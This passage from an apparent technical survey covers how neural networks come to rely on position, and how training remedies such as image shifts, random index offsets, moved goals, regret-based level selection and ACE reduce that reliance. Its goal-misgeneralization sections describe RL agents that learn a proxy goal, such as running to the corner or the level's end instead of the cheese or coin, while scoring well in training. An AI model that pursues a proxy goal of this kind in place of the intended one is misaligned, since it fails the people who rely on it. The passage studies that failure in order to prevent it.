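A network may benefit from position information during training without needing it later. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) adds encodings to Michaeli and Soudry's type of model and gradually turns them off:

x_i = e_i + αp_i,

where e_i is the content of patch i, p_i is its encoding, and α falls to zero by the end of training. The finished model has the original shift-invariant design. It was more accurate than one trained without encodings, and its labels were just as consistent under shifts.

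The same work shows the danger of leaving such information in, though with orientation instead of location. The researchers gave one version of a network called Rapidash access to a fixed frame of reference and trained it on objects that usually had the same orientation. This version was the most accurate on ordinary test data, at 88.0%, but scored only 14.8% when the researchers rotated the objects at random. A version that relaxed the symmetry less drastically scored about 84% on both tests. Choosing the model with the best ordinary test accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the one that relied most on the objects' usual orientation.

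### Tasks that need position

Some networks have too little information about position for their task. *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution* (2018) trained convolutional networks to light up a single pixel, given its row and column. It held back a random fifth of the 3,136 possible positions for testing. The best ordinary network got only 86% of these right after more than an hour of training, although every test pixel was close to training pixels. When the networks were trained on three quarters of the picture and tested on the remaining quarter, the ordinary ones failed completely.

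CoordConv adds two channels to a layer's input, one containing each cell's row number and the other its column number. With these channels, a much smaller network solved both versions of the task perfectly after about ten seconds of training. This result is compatible with padding leaking position information into ordinary networks. A probe can recover approximate coordinates from such a network, but the task requires the network to generate an image from exact coordinates.

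The benefit of adding coordinates depended on the task. CoordConv raised the average overlap between predicted and true boxes from 0.151 to 0.187 for a detector of handwritten digits scattered over a canvas. Adding it to a ResNet-50 made no significant difference to ImageNet classification. With CoordConv, one kind of Atari agent scored significantly higher on some games and significantly lower on none, while another kind showed no immediate difference.

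Evidence is mixed on whether labelling every pixel depends on position more than classification does. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, removing RoPE lowered classification accuracy by 4.5 percentage points but lowered segmentation overlap on ADE20K by only 0.6 points, possibly because the segmentation network puts the patches back on their grid and applies further convolutions, which restore their relative positions. On street scenes, reflected padding did almost as well as zero padding, so designers may be able to remove the zeros there with little loss in performance.

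A robot arm with a fixed camera has a stronger need for position, because it has to convert an object's place in the image into a movement. Some robot controllers use a layer that turns a feature map into a coordinate. In one dimension, it computes

position = Σ_t t · a[t],

where a[t] is the share of the filter's response at location t. If the shares at locations 3, 4 and 5 are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the position is 4, and it becomes 5 when the object moves one place to the right. This gives the policy the object's current location. It doesn't force the policy to use that location, since later layers can still learn to ignore the number and send the arm to the usual place.

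CoordConv has a similar limitation. The CoordConv paper notes that a network can learn to set the weights on the coordinate channels to zero, which makes the layer an ordinary convolution. But when the goal is in the same place in every training example, using the coordinates never increases the training error, so minimizing that error does not require setting those weights to zero.

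## Which changes to training data reduce reliance on location?

Designers can stop location from predicting success by shifting the whole training image, which moves the goal and the scenery together, or by moving the goal within the scene. Suppose a mouse sees a strip of seven columns, with cheese (C) just to the left of a wall (W). The table shows where the mouse would go under three different rules.

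| Strip | "Go to column 5" | "Go to the wall" | "Go to the cheese" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual: · · · · C W · | Column 5 | Column 5 | Column 5 |
| Picture shifted: · · C W · · · | Column 5 | Column 3 | Column 3 |
| Cheese moved: · C · · · W · | Column 5 | Column 5 | Column 2 |

Training on shifted pictures penalises only a mouse that has learned a column number. A mouse that has learned to stop at the wall, or to run right until it hits something, would still get the cheese in the shifted strip, so shifting doesn't discourage wall-based or directional proxies. Training with the cheese in other places also penalises the mouse that has learned to stop at the wall.

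In the Procgen mazes, the top-right corner's position in the image varies with the maze's size, much as it would if the images were shifted. The mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese always in that corner still learned to go there.

### Shifting the picture

Agents that learn from images often train on shifted copies of them. The usual method comes from *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020). The agent stores the images it has seen and trains on them repeatedly. Each time it reuses one, the program adds 4 pixels to every side by repeating the outermost ones, then cuts out a random square of the original size, 84 by 84 pixels. This shifts the image by up to 4 pixels in each direction, which gives 81 possible versions. On three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which an agent controls simulated bodies, the shifts greatly reduced overfitting and closed the performance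 gap between image-processing networks with 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters.

*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020) compared several ways of altering pictures and found that random crops and random translations had the largest effect. With augmentation, an agent that learned from pixels performed four times as well on two versions of one benchmark. In 11 of 15 tasks, it matched an agent that received the simulator's exact state instead of a picture.

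These gains may have little to do with ignoring location. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) points out that the camera in these tasks has a fixed position relative to the agent, so tolerance of shifts should not help much. In a running task called Cheetah Run, an agent trained without shifts made no consistent progress, but switching the shifts off after the first 500,000 steps slightly improved performance. The shifts therefore seem to help mainly by making early learning more stable.

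*Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that shifting the pictures helped in some Atari games and hurt in others, and that shifting each picture with a probability of 0.1 was a good compromise. Many Atari games have a fixed screen on which exact positions matter, which may explain the harm. Shifts helped in DMLab, a set of three-dimensional environments.

The usual shifts of up to 4 pixels are too small to hide an object's approximate location. An object in column 20 ends up somewhere between columns 16 and 24, and one in column 60 between 56 and 64, so a network can still distinguish left from right. In a Procgen maze picture, 4 pixels is about one and a half squares. Larger shifts would hide location better but could push the goal out of view. The random translation in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* avoids this by placing the whole picture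 at a random position inside a larger frame of zeros.

Random shifts remain a common way to alter training images. *Dream to Generalize* (2025) combines them with a stronger alteration that blends each image with an unrelated one. *rQdia* (2025) warns that some alterations change which actions should be rewarded. For example, if an agent earns its reward by moving right, rotating the image may make the recorded reward wrong. Shifting the image is safe because it doesn't change which direction is right, but for the same reason it doesn't remove a habit of running right.

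Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suggest inserting rows or columns of zeros at random places in training pictures, so that the border becomes a less reliable cue to location. They strongly recommend this kind of training for critical uses. They also point out that a single inserted row can trigger a network's border detectors in the wrong place. For example, the filter y[t] = x[t−1] + x[t] gives 1 at the left border of a row of ones and 2 everywhere else. On the row 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 it gives 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2. The fifth cell has the same value as the border, so a network trained on such rows could no longer rely on that value to find the edge.

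Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did not test the suggestion. It would directly imitate only the first layer's padding, because that layer mixes the inserted zeros with neighbouring values, while each later layer adds new zeros around its own feature maps.

### Shifting the token indices

For a transformer with absolute position encodings, numbering the tokens from a random index has the same effect as shifting a picture. Kiyono, Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) tried this for English-to-German translation in *SHAPE*. For each training text, they drew a random whole number k between 0 and 500 and added it to every token's index before computing the sinusoidal encodings, so that an index no longer revealed a token's place in the text. The method adds almost no computation, and k is always 0 after training.

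Kiyono and colleagues tested whether the model still depended on absolute position by joining ten consecutive sentences into one text, then moving the first sentence to the end. They scored the translation of that sentence with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Moving the sentence lowered the score from 28.81 to 20.74 with ordinary encodings, but only from 28.51 to 27.06 with random offsets. The texts came from the training data, so the ordinary model may have memorised some translations at particular positions.

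Random offsets did not reduce the quality of ordinary translations, and they improved it in two harder settings. The table gives average BLEU scores on test texts.

| Setting | Absolute encodings | Absolute encodings with random offsets | Relative encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 30.46 | 30.49 | 30.54 |
| No long sentences in training | 29.22 | 29.80 | 29.86 |
| Ten sentences joined together | 38.23 | 39.09 | Too slow to train |

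In the joined texts, the improvement was especially large for rare words. A rare word occurs at only a few indices in the training data, and random offsets spread it over many more.

A random offset shifts every token's index by the same amount, so a model could still identify the first sentence by comparing each token's index with the first token's. Translation gives a model little reason to do this, but other tasks might. Random offsets would probably not have stopped Ko and colleagues' question-answering models from favouring the first sentence, because a model with relative encodings, which a constant offset does not affect, failed about as badly as the others.

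### Moving the goal

Langosco and colleagues varied the share of CoinRun training levels with a randomly placed coin to test how much variation in the goal's location an agent needs. Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels, the smallest nonzero share they tried, greatly reduced how often the agent ran past the coin to the end of the level. Larger shares reduced this further.

In the Procgen maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random in each level, within a region at the top right that was between 1 and 16 squares wide. As this region grew, the mouse found cheese in other parts of the maze more often, but it continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers were somewhat surprised that the mouse kept using the proxy after it had become imperfect.

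In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different agent and placed the coin at random within a stretch at the right-hand end of each level. When this stretch covered the last 20% of the level, the agent learned to collect coins placed anywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used their own maze game, in which the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, and varied the share of levels where it was placed at random.

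| Experiment | What the researchers varied | How much variation largely prevented the failure |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | Share of levels with the coin anywhere | 2% |
| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | Stretch that contains the coin in every level | The last 20% of the level |
| Maze, Langosco and colleagues | Region that contains the cheese in every level | A large region |
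| Maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Share of levels with the cheese anywhere | About 10% |

### Why the thresholds differ

The 2% and 20% figures for CoinRun don't conflict, because they measure different things. Shah and colleagues chose coin positions in steps of 10% of the level's length. If the range includes both ends, the coin was 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along, which put it a short distance before the end in about two-thirds of the levels.

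A narrow range probably worked in CoinRun because of the game's layout. With coins only near the end, an agent can do well by running right until it sees a coin and then collecting it, which mixes the proxy with the intended goal. This rule also works for coins elsewhere, since the agent starts at the far left and passes them all. The equivalent rule in the maze is to head for the top right and look for cheese on arrival, which is roughly what Mini and colleagues found in the network trained with a five-by-five cheese region. If the cheese is at the bottom right, this rule takes the mouse away from it.

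The difference between 2% in CoinRun and 10% in the maze is harder to explain, because both figures are shares of levels in which the goal could be anywhere. The amount of lost reward does not seem to explain it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues found in *CoinRun* (2023) that a simple program that always moves right, sometimes jumping, still collects a randomly placed coin in 55.5% of levels. An agent that ignored the coin in this way would lose 44.5% of the reward in 2% of levels, or about 0.9% overall. In the maze, a mouse that always went to the corner would lose at most 1% overall if the cheese were elsewhere in 1% of levels. Ordinary training corrected the behaviour only in CoinRun, even though these losses are similar.

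The intended goal may be easier to learn in CoinRun. An agent that can already run and jump needs only a small detour to collect a coin, while a mouse that has learned routes to a single corner has to learn routes to every other square.

How easily the network can detect the proxy also matters. In another of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' tasks, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. When a single input channel marked the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even if the cheese and dish were seldom apart. Adding more channels with the same information made the mouse much more likely to pursue the dish. Hermann and colleagues likewise found that networks favour easily extracted features.

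The agents differed in other ways too. Shah and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent with memory on about 100 million levels instead of 100,000, and kept the version that scored best during training. None of these experiments separates the effects of these differences from the effect of the coin's position.

### Why a few distinguishing levels may not be enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can permit a proxy goal if distinguishing levels are too rare. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let ε be the largest shortfall from the best possible average return that still counts as near-optimal. Returns run from 0 to 1, so a proxy-seeking policy that gets nothing in distinguishing levels but is optimal in the rest loses at most α on average. If α and ε are both 0.01, this policy counts as near-optimal.

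The same policy can do very badly after training. If 90% of the new levels are distinguishing and the policy falls more than 0.5 short of the best return in each, its average loss is more than 0.45. The theorem guarantees that whenever α ≤ ε, some policy is near-optimal in training and pursues the proxy perfectly in the new levels. It doesn't establish whether training will find this policy, because that depends on what the network learns most easily.

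Longer training should reduce ε, so a smaller share of distinguishing levels should be enough. In the dish task, ordinary training with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually overcame the failure after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, ordinary training was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most of the methods described next were after 200 million.

### Choosing levels by regret

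Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent has most to gain. They measure this by regret:

regret = best possible return in the level − the policy's return.

Suppose the cheese is worth 1 and is 20 steps away, and each step after the first multiplies its value by 0.999. The best possible return is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets 0, so its regret is 0.98. If the cheese were in the corner, its regret would be 0.

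Now imagine an adversary that chooses the mixture of levels with the highest expected regret for the current policy. If 1% of levels are like the example and the rest have the cheese in the corner, the mouse loses only 0.0098 on average. The adversary would choose only levels like the example, which raises the loss to 0.98. Minimax expected regret is the objective of finding the policy that does best against such an adversary:

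minimise over policies π: the maximum over level mixtures Λ of regret(π, Λ).

A second theorem shows that this objective rules out goal misgeneralization. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible return on any new mixture of the same levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the policy sees the whole level, so one policy can be optimal in every level. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore 0, and a policy within ε of it loses at most ε on any mixture. They also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of optimal on every mixture is within ε of the minimax optimum.

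Designers don't need to know the proxy goal or which levels are distinguishing, but the guarantee depends on other assumptions:

- The adversary can choose any level that the agent might meet later.
- The reward is correct in those levels. If the designers made a mistake in rewarding unusual cases, the adversary would train the agent on that mistake.
- The policy can observe the whole level. If two levels look the same but require different moves, no policy can be optimal in both, and the bound gains an extra term. CoinRun shows only part of each level, so this weaker guarantee would apply there.
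- The adversary finds the worst mixture. If it falls short by η, the bound grows from ε to ε + η.

### How the methods performed

Two existing training methods approximate this adversary. Robust prioritized level replay stores 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent only on those. ACCEL, a more advanced method, also makes random edits to the stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, so they did not move the cheese.

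Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained simulated mice in 13 by 13 mazes for 200 million steps, varying the share of levels with the cheese away from the corner from 0.001% to 10%. They then tested the mice with cheese in random places. Ordinary training failed until the share of such levels reached about 10%, while all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares. The failing mice still did well when the cheese was in the corner, and they reached the corner when it was elsewhere, so they could navigate but had learned the wrong goal.

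The adversaries succeeded by selecting distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the original mixture. This required extra runs to estimate regret, and training took about 80 minutes instead of 40 on the same hardware.

In a further experiment, the researchers limited the non-corner cheese to a square region around the corner. Agents trained with some regret-based methods still learned to find cheese anywhere. Ordinary training did poorly at every region size, even when the region covered the whole maze.

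### When regret-based training fails

These methods can't select distinguishing levels that they never encounter. All of them failed when every original level had the cheese in the corner and edits could not move it. A version of ACCEL whose edits could place the cheese anywhere succeeded even with such original levels, but someone had to make the cheese's position editable. Shah and colleagues describe this as a core difficulty with varied training data in general, since designers have to anticipate every relevant kind of variation before they use the system.

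Regret is also hard to estimate, because the best possible return is usually unknown. In practice, researchers estimate it as the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level minus its current average return there. If the mouse has never reached the cheese in the example above, this estimate is 0 − 0 = 0, although the true regret is 0.98, so the adversary would not favor the level. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced the estimate with the exact value, which a program computed by solving each maze, ACCEL succeeded at every share they tested above zero.

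The practical estimate worked worst in a version of the game with keys and chests, where ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent seldom achieved a high return in them by chance.

Some mice that had mostly learned the intended goal still failed when the cheese was on particular squares. The researchers found this by testing one mouse from each training set-up in a single maze, with the cheese in 122 different positions.

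Training against an adversary that minimises the agent's return, instead of maximising its regret, does not work, because the adversary can choose mazes in which walls block every route to the cheese. The return in these mazes is always 0, so the agent learns nothing from them. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels this adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the ordinary corner levels. The resulting agents did badly even when the cheese was in its usual place.

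### Learning from levels without rewards

Regret-based training needs rewards in the levels where the goal has moved. Armstrong and colleagues tried to train an agent without those rewards. They first trained it on CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward, and stored the images from its first 50 steps in each.

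In the original levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward. Some of the new pictures separate these goals by showing a coin far from the end, or the end without a coin. The ACE method compares the original and new pictures and produces two candidate reward functions, one for each goal. The agent can then pursue the average of the two, or show a person an example picture for each and ask which is right. When a person picked the function, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels with that function as its reward.

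| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent's small lead over the simple program may come from avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back and collected the coin.

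Armstrong and colleagues present this as a solution to the CoinRun problem, but their best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. They don't report how an agent trained with true rewards in the new levels would have scored, so it is unclear how many misses came from pursuing the wrong goal and how many from a lack of skill. The algorithm is also proprietary, so the result is hard to check or extend to other games. The method still needs levels in which the coin has moved, but it replaces the rewards in those levels with a single choice by a person.

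### More varied robot demonstrations

For a robot arm, moving the goal means recording demonstrations with the object in different places. This evidently helps, since more varied demonstrations largely prevented the failures that Chen and colleagues saw after training π0.5 on a single layout. But there are no robot results showing how the failure changes as the share of moved goals increases, as there are for CoinRun and the mazes.

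The kind of variation matters as well as the amount, because a robot arm can learn an object's usual place in the image, among the other objects, or in the robot's own coordinates. Cropping the images or moving the camera changes only the object's place in the image. Moving the whole table relative to the robot's base also changes the object's place in the robot's coordinates, but not its place among the other objects. To change all three, the object has to move relative to both the table and the robot.

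To discourage the instruction shortcut, in which the policy uses an object's name to move the arm to a remembered place, the demonstrations also need to show the same object in several places under the same instruction. Adding more positions to the dataset isn't enough if each object stays in one place. For example, if the soup is always on the left and the butter always on the right, the policy can memorise both places, and it can still do this after 50 more objects are added, each with its own fixed place.

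The argument about rare distinguishing levels probably applies to demonstrations too, although they involve no rewards. If the soup is in its usual place in 99% of demonstrations, a policy that always reaches there makes large errors in only 1% of them. Collecting more demonstrations in the same proportions would not change this, so developers would have to record a larger share with the soup elsewhere or give those demonstrations more weight in training.
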